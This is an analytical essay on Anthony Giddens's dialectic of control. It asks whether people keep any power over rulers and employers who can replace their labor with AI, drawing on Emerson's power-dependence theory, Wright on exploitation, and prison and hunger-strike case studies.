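# Giddens's dialectic of control when superiors no longer need their subordinates' labor

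## Giddens's claim that subordinates always keep some power

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed the dialectic of control, a concept in social theory, in the 1970s and 1980s. He held that in any lasting relation between unequal parties, such as an employer and a workforce or a government and its population, the weaker party always has some means of influencing the stronger one. The concept bears on whether people keep any power over a ruler or an employer who can do without them.

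Until recently, the question came up for only some groups at a time. An employer could replace a worker, but usually with another worker or with a machine that other workers had to build and run. A king who distrusted his subjects could hire foreign soldiers, but they were people too. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question for everyone at once, since it might supply the work and cooperation that the powerful have always had to get from some group of people.

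Giddens called the two parties superiors and subordinates, and he meant the terms to cover groups and institutions as well as people. The power that subordinates have over their superiors can be called counter-power, though the term is not his.

### Action and structure

The dialectic of control is part of structuration theory, Giddens's general theory of society, which he set out most fully in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He described the book as an extended reflection on Marx's remark that people make history, but not in circumstances of their own choosing.

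Giddens thought earlier sociologists had tended to keep one half of that remark and lose the other. Functionalists and structuralists explained conduct by the needs or hidden codes of whole societies, which left individuals little role. Interpretive sociologists started from individual experience and had little to say about constraint. Giddens wanted a single account of both individual action and constraint. By "structure" he meant the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, and he argued that these last only because people keep drawing on them. In one of his examples, someone who speaks correct English relies on the grammar of English and unintentionally helps to keep it in existence.

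*Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979) contains an earlier version of the theory. *Giddens on agents and structures*, a short essay on that book, objects that Giddens never makes clear what a structure or an institution is, such as whether the IBM corporation is just a very large set of interactions or something over and above them. The objection seems fair, but the dialectic of control does not depend on the answer. It draws on the wider theory for the idea that people have to keep any system of domination going and know a good deal about how it works.

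### Agency, power and resources

In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens defines agency by capability, whereas many philosophers define an agent as someone who acts on intentions. For Giddens, a person is the agent of an event if he or she could have acted differently and the event would then not have happened. If a practical joker balances a cup of coffee so that whoever picks it up will spill it, the person who picks it up does the spilling, even though the joker intended it.

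Agents then have power by definition. In *The Nation-State and Violence*, Giddens (1985) calls power in its most general sense transformative capacity, the capability to intervene in events and alter them. This is a very thin notion of power, since anyone who can switch on a light has some.

Giddens's notion of agency also applies under severe constraint. He insists that people who say they "had no choice" were still acting, unlike someone who blinks at a sudden movement. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection understands the threat and weighs it before paying. He could refuse, though the consequences would be terrible. Agency in this sense is easy to have, but how much people can accomplish with it depends on their resources.

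Giddens distinguishes two kinds of resources. Allocative resources give command over material things, including natural forces, and authoritative resources give command over people's activities. His earlier book, *A Contemporary Critique of Historical Materialism* (1981), lists both. The allocative resources are raw materials and sources of energy, tools and technology, and finished goods. The authoritative resources are the organization of time and space, meaning who has to be where and when, as in a factory's shifts; the way a society distributes its members and relates them to one another; and the chances in life that different people get.

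Allocative and authoritative resources are means of exercising power, and they have effects only when somebody uses them. Giddens did not think that either kind mattered more in general, which was among his main disagreements with Marx. Machines let a superior use allocative resources, or command over things, to get what used to require authoritative resources, or command over people. An owner who wants a field harvested by hand needs authoritative resources, because people have to turn up and do as they are told, while an owner with a self-driving harvester needs only allocative ones.

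Resources are unequal in most lasting relations. Giddens calls this structured inequality domination, without implying that it is always bad. He calls the relations themselves relations of autonomy and dependence, in which each party, including the stronger one, can do some things on its own and relies on the other for the rest. A large corporation generates a great deal of power, but what any one executive can do with it depends on getting others to comply. Giddens remarks that when people at the top complain that their hands are tied, the complaint is "not wholly disingenuous".

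### The statement of 1984

The standard formulation of the dialectic of control comes in the first chapter of *The Constitution of Society*. Power in any social system that lasts, Giddens writes, presumes regular relations of autonomy and dependence between actors or collectivities. But "all forms of dependence offer some resources" with which subordinates can influence what their superiors do. Spelled out, with the definitions above filled in, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

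1. Anyone who acts has power, in the thin sense of being able to make a difference.
2. In a social system that lasts, this power operates within regular relations of autonomy and dependence.
3. Every form of dependence gives the subordinates some resources.
4. Subordinates who know how to use those resources can influence their superiors.

Giddens applies his claim to all forms of dependence, but he claims only that subordinates have some resources for influencing their superiors. The claim also concerns relations that last for some time, so it would seem to exclude a single robbery and a relation that the superior has ended.

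Giddens does not argue in the passage for the third step, which is the one that needs support: that a person who depends on someone has some hold over them. The usual argument is that the dependence is mutual. Nandan (1998), in *The dialectic of power*, follows Giddens and the sociologist Ira Cohen in making two claims. The first is that however heavily subordinates depend on a superior, they can always respond in some way the superior does not want. The second is that a superior who tries to achieve something through subordinates always depends on how they respond.

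Much of the disagreement about AI comes from the difference between two easily confused claims, one about what subordinates can do and the other about what their superior needs. The second claim applies only while the superior is trying to get something done through those particular people. An employer who uses a machine to do the job instead no longer meets that condition. The former employees can still respond in unwelcome ways, but whether the employer has any reason to care is an open question.

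Giddens qualified the claim in a later chapter of the book, *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*. He defines control there as the capability to influence the circumstances in which others act. He says the dialectic of control always operates in power struggles, but the use that subordinates can make of their resources "differs very substantially between different social contexts". So a case of very weak subordinates does not refute him. The claim also offers less comfort than it may seem to, since subordinates who always keep some power may still have hardly any.

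Recent research on platform work supports this qualification. In platform work, software assigns jobs to drivers, couriers and freelancers and rates their performance. Williams and Rani (2025), using surveys that the International Labour Office ran between 2017 and 2023, describe platform workers who combine informal and formal resistance. But *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticizes earlier studies for assuming that every worker can use the same tactics, when workers differ in their motives and resources.

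### A bank in Fiji

Nandan's article is a case study of the state-owned Fiji Development Bank in the 1990s. The bank ran its branches and lending divisions as profit centers, each under a manager who answered to head office. Head office monitored them through monthly reports on indicators such as arrears, write-offs, collections and profit. Bonuses and promotions depended on the results. Nandan interviewed all fourteen profit-center managers along with three general managers and the managing director, gave the profit-center managers a questionnaire, and read the bank's internal documents.

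Most of the managers told him that they couldn't cheat because the indicators were so closely linked that manipulating one would show up in another. He found that they cheated anyway, or at least arranged their figures a good deal. They wrote off bad loans, which lowered arrears and raised the collection rate. They pressed to have large problem loans moved to a special unit at head office, which by June 1996 held thirty such accounts worth about $33 million. They had wide discretion over how much to set aside for doubtful debts, because the rule compared each loan with the value of its security, and the bank's own lending officers usually valued that security. In the yearly budget talks they settled for targets they knew they could reach. A few had, in the past, written checks on loan money that the borrower had not yet drawn and booked it as income.

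The branch managers could do this because they knew the clients and the local conditions, and they kept the raw data from which head office calculated its indicators. Head office could not replace that knowledge from a distance. One general manager hardly ever visited the branches, and managers with well-connected clients bypassed him and went directly to the managing director. The managing director's only target was the bank's net profit, which he told Nandan he could meet only if all the profit centers met their targets.

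Nandan's case illustrates Giddens's claim well but is weak evidence that it holds universally, and Nandan himself says that one cannot generalize from the case. He used the dialectic of control to interpret the case and did not set out to test it. The branch managers' gains were also small. Senior managers knew about the tactics, considered them short-term and expected the auditors to catch them eventually, and the managing director made the final decision on every transfer to the special unit. The branch managers improved their own appraisals, but head office still set the terms of those appraisals. Their power over head office also came from information it needed and could not get elsewhere. If head office had been able to see the clients and accounts for itself, most of these tactics would have been hard to use.

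### Withholding and disrupting

Giddens explains that to "act otherwise" means being able to intervene in the world or to refrain from intervening. He treats these as two sides of one capability, which is enough for his purposes, but the difference between them matters a great deal to the question of what happens when superiors stop needing people.

Subordinates can have power by withholding something, as when workers strike, soldiers refuse to march, or taxpayers do not pay. The strength of this power depends on how badly the superior needs what is withheld and whether they can get it elsewhere. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day for a wage of 60. If nobody and nothing else can do the job, a day's refusal costs the employer 40. If a machine can do it for 70 a day, the refusal costs only 10. Once the machine costs 60 or less, the refusal costs the employer nothing and gives the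 worker no leverage.

Power that comes from intervening is the power to disrupt, for example by sabotaging machinery, blocking roads, rioting or rebelling. Disruption can harm superiors whether or not they need anything from the people involved. A landlord who has no use for his former tenants still has to worry that they will burn his barns. The strength of this power depends on what the subordinates can reach and damage, how well the superior can protect it, and what the superior can do to them afterwards.

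Real cases often mix withholding and disruption. Strikers who picket a gate withhold their own work and disrupt other people's. The Fijian managers withheld some information and falsified some, and falsifying is an intervention. But they could falsify the figures only because head office relied on them to supply those figures. Much disruption depends on access that people have because somebody needs them to do a job, as when a clerk corrupts the records or an engineer stops the plant. Replacing them would remove their power to withhold and reduce their power to disrupt to that of an outsider.

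### Five views

Giddens developed the dialectic of control without considering AI, and he assumed that societies depend on humans to keep them going. He noted in passing in *The Nation-State and Violence* that "not all agents are human beings", but the book applies the dialectic of control to the history of states and their populations. There are at least five possible views on whether his claim would still hold for humanity as a whole if AI could replace human work and cooperation.

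1. Every agent keeps counter-power, because it belongs to agency itself, and someone who had none would not be an agent at all.
2. Counter-power depends on what the superior needs, so it shrinks as substitutes improve, and AI that could do everything people do would leave humanity as a whole with very little.
3. Human work will stay necessary, because there will always be things that people do better or more cheaply than machines, or that others want a person to do.
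4. Rights and property can take the place of the power of labor, so that people who no longer work still have votes, legal claims and a share of what the machines produce.
5. Humans will become dependent on AI without anyone gaining the control that they lose, so that rulers and owners end up with less power along with everybody else.

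## The view that every agent keeps counter-power

On the first of the five views, people have some power over their superiors simply because they can act, whether or not anyone needs their work. If this view is right, people would still have counter-power even if AI took over every job, because they would still be agents.

### The argument from agency

Giddens put the view most sharply in *Central Problems in Social Theory*. Someone who takes no part at all in the dialectic of control, he wrote there, in a sentence that Nandan quotes, "ceases to be an agent". In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens again held that people stop being agents if they lose the capability to make a difference. The two passages together give roughly this argument:

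1. To act is to be able to act otherwise.
2. Anyone who can act otherwise can make some difference to what happens, and so has power in the thin sense.
3. Constraint does not remove this ability, even when every option is terrible.
4. The things that agents can affect include what other agents do.
5. So subordinates who are still agents can affect what their superiors do.
6. A person who can affect nothing has stopped being an agent, and is no longer one of two parties to a power relation.

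The first three steps are nearly definitions, and the only way to reject them is to define agency differently. Giddens states the fourth in passing, when he lists influence over other people's powers among agents' powers. The fifth does not strictly follow from the fourth, because a prisoner may be able to cheer up the man in the next cell and still have no effect on the prison governor.

Ira Cohen's 1989 restatement closes part of this gap by starting from the relation between the two parties. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had used the term "double contingency" for the fact that, in any interaction, each party's reaction depends on what the other does, so each has chances to reward or punish the other. According to Nandan, Cohen objected that Parsons saw the shared norms in this but missed the power. Cohen therefore defined relational power as the ability to secure outcomes that depend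 on what other people do.

Cohen's version specifies more exactly than Giddens's that subordinates keep the possibility of an unwelcome response. This requires the superior to have some reason to mind the response, and the second of the five views starts from that condition.

Defenders of the first view can answer that even a superior with no use for people's work still wants them to stay out of the way, and people can choose whether to do so. The superior therefore has to give them some reason to keep quiet or else pay for walls and guards, and in both cases they have changed what the superior does. On this reading, people have at least the power to make a superior spend resources on containing them, because containment always requires some.

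Giddens also thought that superiors can never fully contain their subordinates. In 1979 he suggested that the more rigid an organization's lines of authority are, the more openings people find for getting around them. In a 1987 text that Nandan also quotes, he added that the timetables and layouts that expose people to their supervisors at some moments hide them at others, and that people slip out of sight even in open workplaces. This is plausible, but it assumes that overseers have limited attention, and it would carry less weight if watching everyone all the time became cheap.

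### A prison in New Jersey

Prisons are a natural test of the view. The state has little use for most prisoners' labor but cannot send them away, and it has the walls, the weapons and control of the food. Giddens, arguing against the philosopher Michel Foucault, remarked that "complete and austere institutions" like these are the exception in modern societies (quoted in Green, 2015, *Transcending the Carceral Archipelago*). If even prisoners have counter-power, most people outside should have more.

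The classic study is *The Society of Captives* (1958), in which the American sociologist Gresham Sykes described the maximum-security state prison in Trenton, New Jersey. On paper the guards had nearly total power, but it was not enough to run the prison. They needed the prisoners to get up, go to meals, keep the noise down, and do the cooking, the laundry and the work in the shops. Force could move a man from one place to another, but it was a poor way to get him to do a complicated job, and it was risky because the prisoners heavily outnumbered the guards. Further punishment added little to what the men already suffered. The guards also had few rewards to offer, since prisoners got mail, visits and time off their sentences from the start and could only lose them.

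A guard's superiors judged him by how orderly his cellblock was, so guards made deals with prisoners. They overlooked small breaches of the rules in return for obedience on larger matters, and some let trusted prisoners take over minor duties, including paperwork and locking doors. Guards also knew that they might be taken hostage in the next riot, and that their treatment of prisoners would matter then.

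The prisoners therefore had a good deal more power than the rulebook gave them, which supports the view's conclusion. It gives much less support to the reasoning behind that conclusion, because the prisoners gained nearly everything they did through the guards' need for something from them. Testing whether their power came from their capacity to act or from the guards' needs would require a case where prisoners were just as capable of acting but their guards needed less.

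A study of an English prison comes fairly close. For *Power, Adaptation and Resistance in a Late-Modern Men's Prison* (2007), the criminologist Ben Crewe spent ten months in Wellingborough, a medium-security prison with about 520 men, and interviewed 72 prisoners and 20 members of staff. The prisoners found most officers reasonable, and life on the landings more humane than it used to be. But the officers no longer made the decisions that prisoners cared about most. Managers and specialists such as psychologists and probation officers had the final say on release, and they relied on written reports. "The power of the pen is really mighty," one prisoner told him. Television in the cell, extra visits and progress toward release all depended on a record of good behavior. Prisoners generally thought open defiance was useless.

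Landing officers had less to give at Wellingborough than at Trenton, so a deal with them was worth less to prisoners. The men in the two prisons were equally agents in Giddens's sense, yet their counter-power seems to have differed a lot. The comparison is rough because the prisons were in different countries, half a century apart, and held men at different levels of security. Crewe cautions that long-serving prisoners who remembered harsher times were often remembering higher-security prisons. Still, if the men were equally agents in both prisons, agency cannot explain the difference in their counter-power.

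A defender of this view might reply that the calm at Wellingborough was misleading, and Crewe agrees that it was, at least partly. He borrows political scientist James Scott's idea of a public transcript, the show of agreement that subordinates put on in front of their superiors, which may hide a great deal of quiet evasion. So obedient behavior does not show that people have no power. But hidden contempt for the governor does not affect what the governor does, and Crewe warns against counting every expression of identity as resistance.

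The prison literature also describes a kind of counter-power that requires neither useful labor nor a riot. In 1965 the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen described prisoners who held officials to their own rules and moral standards, which he called censoriousness. According to Crewe, individual prisoners had significant influence through it. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that people can affect a superior who doesn't need their labor. Censoriousness works on officials who care about following their own rules, or who answer to someone who cares whether they do.

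The British authorities also responded to disruption by trying, after serious disturbances in 1990, to make prisons cleaner and to root out brutality and racism among staff. They also brought in smaller wings, fewer communal areas and more cameras, which made the next protest harder to organize. The prisoners had influenced their superiors, as Giddens says subordinates can, but some of the resulting changes worked against them. The argument from agency doesn't require superiors to respond as their subordinates would want.

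### Hunger strikes and solitary confinement

A hunger striker has no labor to withhold and usually nothing to damage, but refuses to cooperate in staying alive. This refusal puts pressure on jailers who, for whatever reason, do not want the prisoner to die.

British suffragettes took up the hunger strike in 1909. The authorities released the first striker, Marion Wallace Dunlop, after she had gone 91 hours without food. Within months the government was force-feeding others, and in 1913 Parliament passed the law known as the Cat and Mouse Act, which let officials release a weakened prisoner and arrest her again when she had recovered. The women made the government change its methods more than once, though it never gave up the power to imprison them. In 1981 ten Irish republicans starved to death on hunger strike in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland. The British government refused them the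 political status they were striking for, but a few days after the strike ended it granted one of their five demands, to let prisoners wear their own clothes.

In July 2013, four men in long-term isolation at Pelican Bay State Prison in California called a hunger strike, and about 30,000 prisoners across the state refused meals. Two years later, California settled a lawsuit brought by Pelican Bay prisoners and agreed to stop putting people in indefinite solitary confinement merely for belonging to a gang. This is probably one of the strongest cases for the first view. The state had no use for the men's work and had isolated them about as thoroughly as a prison system can, which should have made it even harder for them to act with others.

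But their success depended on lawyers, a federal court, thousands of fellow prisoners, and some state legislators who promised hearings. Hunger strikes seem to work through third parties whom the superior has to take seriously, such as voters, judges, allied governments or the prison's own doctors, so a ruler who answered to none of them could let the striker die.

A ruler could even take away subordinates' ability to refuse. Early in 2006, the US military at Guantánamo Bay began strapping hunger strikers into restraint chairs and feeding them through tubes. The military reported that the number of strikers fell from more than eighty to a handful within weeks.

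### The strait-jacket

In a 1982 text that Crewe quotes, Giddens allowed for something like the restraint chair by excluding from the dialectic of control only the person who is "kept totally confined and controlled". Dickie-Clark (1984), in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, gives the example of someone in a strait-jacket, but only as a possible exception. In his account of Giddens's position, the weaker party otherwise always has some autonomy, "even if it is only the desperate act of suicide".

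This sets the minimum very low. A person's death may be a defeat for a superior who needed that person or who has to account for the death to others. Any other superior loses nothing by it. Someone who can still choose to die can reasonably be called an agent, but that hardly shows they have power over anyone else.

The strait-jacket raises a further difficulty with the phrase "ceases to be an agent". Under the theory, someone with no counter-power at all would no longer count as an agent, so the claim that every agent has counter-power would still be true. The claim therefore does not guarantee that people will keep any power or remain agents, although it sounds as if it does.

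Superiors have rarely gone as far as the strait-jacket, partly because it defeats most of their purposes. A person in a strait-jacket cannot harvest a field and has to be fed by someone else. Slaveholders, factory owners and army commanders all had to leave people enough freedom of movement to be useful, which also let them resist. A superior who wants no work from anyone does not face this trade-off, though restraining a whole population this way would still be extremely expensive.

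### Whether Giddens overstates what agents can do

Many sociologists have objected to Giddens's concept of agency on more general grounds, and Green collects several of their objections. The criminologists Stephen Farrall and Ben Bowling used structuration theory to study how offenders give up crime, but found that it gave no sense of how power differs between people or groups, or over the course of a life. Zygmunt Bauman thought Giddens failed to place people properly within the networks of others on whom they depend. Margaret Archer argued that he neglected the constraints on what people can do.

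One of Archer's examples is a country that sets out to teach everyone to read. However determined its people are, how long this takes depends on how many of them can already read and teach the rest at the start, and earlier generations settled that number. Robert Archer (1999), a different sociologist, makes the related argument that structuration theory presents structure as more enabling than constraining and as something people could transform at any moment, which makes subordinates look stronger than they are.

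A more specific criticism is that Giddens equates having a choice with having the power to make a difference. The chapter *Agency and change* points out that he does this when he identifies agency with having been able to act otherwise. But people can have a choice between several options, none of which makes a difference to what they care about. A thesis chapter, *Giddens's Structuration Theory*, finds that he never clearly states the mechanisms that connect a capable individual to the wider system.

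The charge, as it applies to superiors and subordinates, is that the argument from agency proves only that people can do something. Suppose a company dismisses a worker, and he writes it a letter of protest every morning. He could do otherwise, and his letters make some difference to the world, since someone has to handle them. But if nobody in charge ever reads them, he has no power over the company. Green distinguishes "power to" from "power over". The dismissed worker has the power to write letters, but the dialectic of control is supposed to give him some power over his superiors.

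Green defends Giddens against the general objections, arguing that he deliberately separated power from its distribution and left inequality to the study of resources. Green grants that Giddens did not deal with inequality very thoroughly, but denies that he overlooked it. In a passage quoted in *the individual as product and producer*, Giddens wrote that neither structure nor action determines the other, and that the constraints on people vary through history.

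Blunden (2026), in *Anthony Giddens' Critique of Structuralism*, adds to the defense by explaining that, for Giddens, constraint works through people's reasons. When everyone in some position does the same thing, it is usually because they have few options and sensible grounds for taking the same one, though it can look as though a force were pushing them. Calling them agents describes how constraint operates on them, and that constraint can still be severe. Blunden's main criticism is that Giddens has no good account of how people deal with conflicting motives, but he considers the account of constraint a large advance on treating people as dupes of the system.

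These replies successfully defend Giddens against the charge that he exaggerated, but they do little to support the first view. If the strength of people's counter-power depends on their resources, we cannot infer anything about its strength from the fact that they are agents.

### If nobody needs the labor

If AI did all the work and supplied all the cooperation that superiors now get from people, the first four steps of the argument would be as true as before. People could still refuse to leave their homes or hand over their land, which would matter where a superior wanted those things. But most of their remaining power would be the power to disrupt, along with any influence they had on third parties.

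The argument sets no minimum on how much counter-power an agent keeps. It also applies to each person separately, and billions of people with a little power each would not necessarily have much together. A group can combine its members' powers only if they coordinate. The California prisoners did this, but smaller wings and extra cameras made it harder in British prisons.

The concept of agency does not settle how much subordinates could do if their superiors no longer needed their labor. That would depend on other facts, including whether anyone with influence over the superiors cared what happened to the subordinates. A government would have to take people seriously if it relied on power lines and ports that any angry crowd could reach, but it might have much less need to if it relied on a few sites guarded by machines.

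## The view that counter-power depends on the superior's need

The second of the five views is that subordinates have counter-power only because their superior needs something from them, and that this power grows with the need. The view accounts for the prisoners at Trenton, who won their concessions because the guards needed them to cook, clean and keep quiet. It also has some support in Giddens's writing.

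### The premise of 1985

Giddens restates the dialectic of control in *The Nation-State and Violence*, published a year after the standard formulation of 1984. He again begins from agency and power, then writes that subordinates can respond with strategies and sanctions of their own, however much control superiors have, "since their power presumes the active compliance of others". The 1984 statement did not include this reason, that superiors have to get people to do things.

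If subordinates can push back because the superior's power requires their compliance, they would seem to have no leverage over a superior whose power did not require it. Giddens did not draw this conclusion and probably would not have accepted it, since he says in the same paragraph that even the weakest and most oppressed people can carve out some autonomy. He seems to have assumed that power over people always requires their compliance.

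His definitions make this nearly a truism. In the book, control is what some agents do to get and keep the compliance of others, and rule is control that has become fairly stable, so nobody can rule without compliance. But a superior can do a great deal to people without ruling them in this sense. A government that floods a valley to make a reservoir changes the life of everyone who lived there, and all it wants from them is that they leave. The word "active" also matters, because a superior who wants people to stay out of a field, rather than harvest it, needs only passive compliance, most of which a good fence can secure.

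Giddens also thought that superiors who try to control more of what people do end up with less stable arrangements. He mentions the "effort-bargains" that prison and asylum staff have to strike with inmates, such as the guards' deals at Trenton. On this account, subordinates gain leverage from their superior's ambitions, because a superior who wants more from them has to bargain more. It is less clear what happens to subordinates when superiors want nothing from them.

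### Villages that rulers left alone

Giddens's history of the state contains a partial answer. He distinguishes the scope of rule, or how much of people's activity a ruler controls, from its intensity, or how severe the ruler's sanctions are. Many premodern rulers could have a disobedient subject killed, so their rule was as intense as possible, but its scope was small because they had no regular means of influencing most of their subjects' daily lives.

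Distance was a large part of the reason. The chapter *Administrative Power, Internal Pacification* describes how bad Britain's roads were before the turnpikes, and notes that mail rarely traveled faster than ten miles an hour over long distances until the middle of the nineteenth century. Rulers had some local sources of information, such as parish priests in medieval Europe and informers in China, but they could regularly watch only the cities, and not very well. According to Giddens, they also did not need most people to believe in them, as long as the dominant groups did.

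Giddens calls the resulting arrangement "segmental autonomy". The political center and the villages needed little from each other. Villagers met certain obligations to the state, which soldiers could enforce, and received a few services in return. They otherwise ran their own affairs, and they and the king had little influence over each other.

Modern governments want much more from their populations. Giddens puts surveillance at the center of this change, meaning both storing information about people and supervising them directly. He argues that a state that governs this way has many more dealings with its people, and that the more each side relies on the other, the better subordinates' chances of influencing their rulers. He uses this to explain why modern states tend toward polyarchy, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's term for government that keeps responding to its citizens'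 preferences.

Giddens then pairs three kinds of surveillance with three kinds of rights. Policing goes with civil rights, which people defend in court. The state's monitoring of its own administration goes with political rights, which they contest in parliaments and councils. Managers' supervision of workers goes with economic rights, which they fight for mainly in the workplace. In each case, superiors need the surveillance for their power, and subordinates can fight over it. Subordinates had to fight for these rights, and Giddens criticizes the sociologist T. H. Marshall for treating the growth of citizens' rights as a kind of natural evolution. He points out that Bismarck gave German workers welfare rights to stop them from getting political ones.

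This is plausible as an account of Western Europe, but it would be hard to test. Giddens stretches "polyarchy" to cover tendencies in nation-states of every kind, including dictatorships, so few cases could count against him. Whether surveillance leads to mutual reliance also depends on its purpose. A government that registers young men in order to conscript them needs them to turn up, but one that tracks people only to keep them away from a pipeline needs nothing further from them, so the tracking gives them little to bargain with.

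The villages had their independence because the king needed little from them, he could not easily reach them, and they grew their own food. This history offers some hope that rulers who come to need little again might also leave people alone. People would then exchange influence for independence, which might not be a bad exchange. But that hope relies on only the first of the three reasons.

Reaching people now takes far less time and fewer helpers. Giddens reports that in 1920 an American long-distance telephone call took about a quarter of an hour and as many as eight operators to set up. Better connections had cut the time to two minutes by 1930, and automatic switching cut it to one minute by 1950. Cameras, phones and software have since made it easier to watch people in a similar way. A ruler could therefore need as little from the population as a medieval king did and still reach further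 into their lives than any government of Giddens's time. His history has no example of that combination. Such a ruler might leave people alone, since interfering takes effort and resources and may bring no benefit, but they would be independent only for as long as the ruler chose. Most people now rent or buy their homes and buy their food, so if nobody needed their labor, they would have no village economy to go back to.

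### Emerson's theory of dependence

Giddens says that more mutual reliance brings more influence, but he doesn't explain how the two are related. The American sociologist Richard Emerson had already worked out a simple theory of this relationship in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He thought it was a mistake to call a person or group powerful without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relation between two parties. His view conflicts with the argument from agency, which derives counter-power from what subordinates are like.

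Call the superior A and the subordinate B; either can be a person or a group. Emerson defines two quantities:

- **Dependence.** A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B helps A to get, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. The cost of getting them elsewhere counts too.
- **Power.** B's power over A is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome.

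Emerson's central claim is that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, or Pba = Dab in his notation. Likewise, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. Power here is a potential that B may have without ever using. Emerson uses the word "proportional" for how dependence varies with wants and alternatives, but he leaves the exact relationship to research. The theory therefore predicts which way power will shift, but not by how much.

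Each party has some power because the other depends on it to some degree, and the stronger party's advantage is the difference between their power. A relation can be balanced when both parties need each other badly or when neither needs the other much. A medieval king and his villages were perhaps closer to the second kind of balance than a modern government and its citizens are, though neither pair was ever equal.

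Emerson illustrates the effect of a substitute with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and gets to know A but not B. B has not changed, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why.

A substitute may be worth more to the superior than his subordinates are, in which case it does more than cancel their leverage. Suppose a landowner's tenants do farm work worth 100 a year to him after he has paid them. If they all walk out, he turns to the best available substitute. The table gives the value of that substitute to him, after its costs, and his loss from the walkout.

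| Best substitute | Worth to the landowner | What a walkout costs him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Less skilled workers from another district | 60 | 40 |
| Harvesting machines | 98 | 2 |
| Machines that also farm the ground under the tenants' cottages | 110 | −10 (he gains 10) |

The tenants' work is worth 100 in every row, but the landowner would give up at most the figure in the last column to keep them. Emerson makes a similar point about prestige. He suggests that people value physicists above plumbers mainly because physicists are harder to replace, and less because physics matters more.

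The tenants also lose nearly all their leverage before the machines are as good as they are, since a slightly worse substitute leaves them with 2 out of the original 100. In practice they would have somewhat more than this, because machines take time to arrive and the landowner may not trust the machines. A walkout during harvest week could still hurt him badly, but only until he had the machines in his barn.

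In the last row, threatening to leave gives the tenants no leverage, because the landowner would be better off if they left. They might persuade him to keep them by offering to work for 10 less, but then they would be the ones making concessions.

The table leaves out the power to disrupt, though in one sense the landowner also depends on the tenants not to burn his barns. Emerson's definition may be broad enough to include this, because he counts the ability to hinder what someone wants as well as the ability to provide it, and he says that his idea of dependence covers most if not all forms of power. But including disruption would make the second view much less informative, because better substitutes for the tenants' labor would no longer imply less counter-power. A harvester can replace their labor, but it doesn't stop them from burning the barns. It seems better to take the view as a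 claim about the power to withhold.

### How subordinates can restore the balance

Emerson expected unbalanced relations to change, because the stronger party will be tempted to use its advantage. The weaker party may respond by changing its values until the demands on it hurt less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. He thinks this may be part of what happens when members of low castes come to accept their position. Cost reduction makes the relation more bearable but leaves the weaker party open to further demands.

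Four changes, which Emerson calls balancing operations, would reduce the imbalance itself. In the case of the tenants they would look something like this:

1. The tenants come to want less of what the landowner provides.
2. They find another source for it, such as a second landowner or a plot of their own.
3. The landowner comes to want more of what they provide. Emerson thinks this usually happens when the weaker party gives the stronger one status, since prestige costs little to give and many people value it highly.
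4. The tenants cut him off from his alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with other people he might turn to. Emerson's example is the labor movement.

If the tenants wanted less or found another source, they would depend less on the landowner and he would have less power over them, but they would have no more power over him. Taken far enough, this would lead to something like the independence of the old villages, with each side able to ignore the other. People who could manage this would be better off, but it requires another source to exist.

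By giving the landowner status, tenants might keep some power over him even when he has machines. A man who enjoys being the lord of a village full of respectful tenants has a reason to keep them even if he doesn't need their labor. That reason is fragile, because he may lose interest, or may enjoy the respect of a dozen tenants about as much as that of a thousand.

Coalitions have historically been the most important of the four, and they depend on what the substitute is. When the landowner can replace the tenants only with workers from another district, the tenants can ask those workers to join them. If they agree, the substitute's value to the landowner falls from 60 back toward 0, and his loss from a walkout rises from 40 toward 100. The tenants can't recruit a harvester, but they may still be able to cut the landowner off by recruiting the people who build, fuel and repair it, as long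 as he needs such people and they are willing to help. Tenants could also try to get the machines banned, but they would need influence over whoever makes the laws.

### Exploitation and exclusion

The last row of the table corresponds to a distinction that Wright (2004) draws in a chapter on class. Erik Olin Wright was an American Marxist sociologist who wanted to say exactly what makes a relation exploitative. He gives three conditions:

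1. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
2. This is so because the exploited are shut out from certain productive resources, such as land.
3. Being shut out lets the exploiters appropriate the labor of the exploited.

When the first two conditions hold but the third does not, Wright calls the relation nonexploitative economic oppression. One group still gains at the other's expense by keeping it from resources, but it takes no labor from that group and so does not need it. This can be much worse for the victims than exploitation, though the name may suggest otherwise. In the table, assuming the tenants work for the landowner because they have no land of their own, he exploits them as long as their work is worth more to him than any substitute. Once he has machines that could use the ground under their cottages, he wants the ground but has no use for the tenants.

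Wright illustrates the difference with European settlers in North America and southern Africa, who took land from the people living there. In South Africa, the settlers then relied on those people's labor, first as tenant farmers and farmhands and later in the mines. In North America, they did not rely on Native Americans' labor, and Wright says they could therefore pursue a strategy of genocide when Native Americans resisted. He cites the nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and remarks that nobody ever said this about workers. Even an employer who wants obedient workers wants them alive. The two regions also differed in many other ways, so the comparison helps explain Wright's idea but is limited as evidence for it.

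Wright thinks being needed also gives people some power. Employers have to get effort out of workers, and workers always keep some control over how hard they try, because they are "conscious agents, not robots". Employers must therefore pay for supervision, surveillance and penalties, and workers have power to the extent that they can raise those costs. Wright agrees with Giddens that people's agency makes them hard to control, but he thinks this matters because somebody is trying to get work out of them. An employer would lose no work if a person whose effort nobody wants were just as stubborn.

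Wright's South African example also shows that subordinates may gain little from being needed. White settlers depended on black labor for generations and still kept black South Africans from voting and from owning most of the land. Emerson's equations help explain how this could happen. The settlers' dependence gave black workers some power over them, but shutting the workers out of the land made the workers depend even more on the settlers, who kept a large advantage. A superior who needs people also has a motive to stop them from leaving, as owners of slaves and serfs did. Being needed therefore seems to protect people's lives more reliably than their freedom, and even with some bargaining power they may have to accept terrible terms.

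### Opponents who do not depend on the resisters

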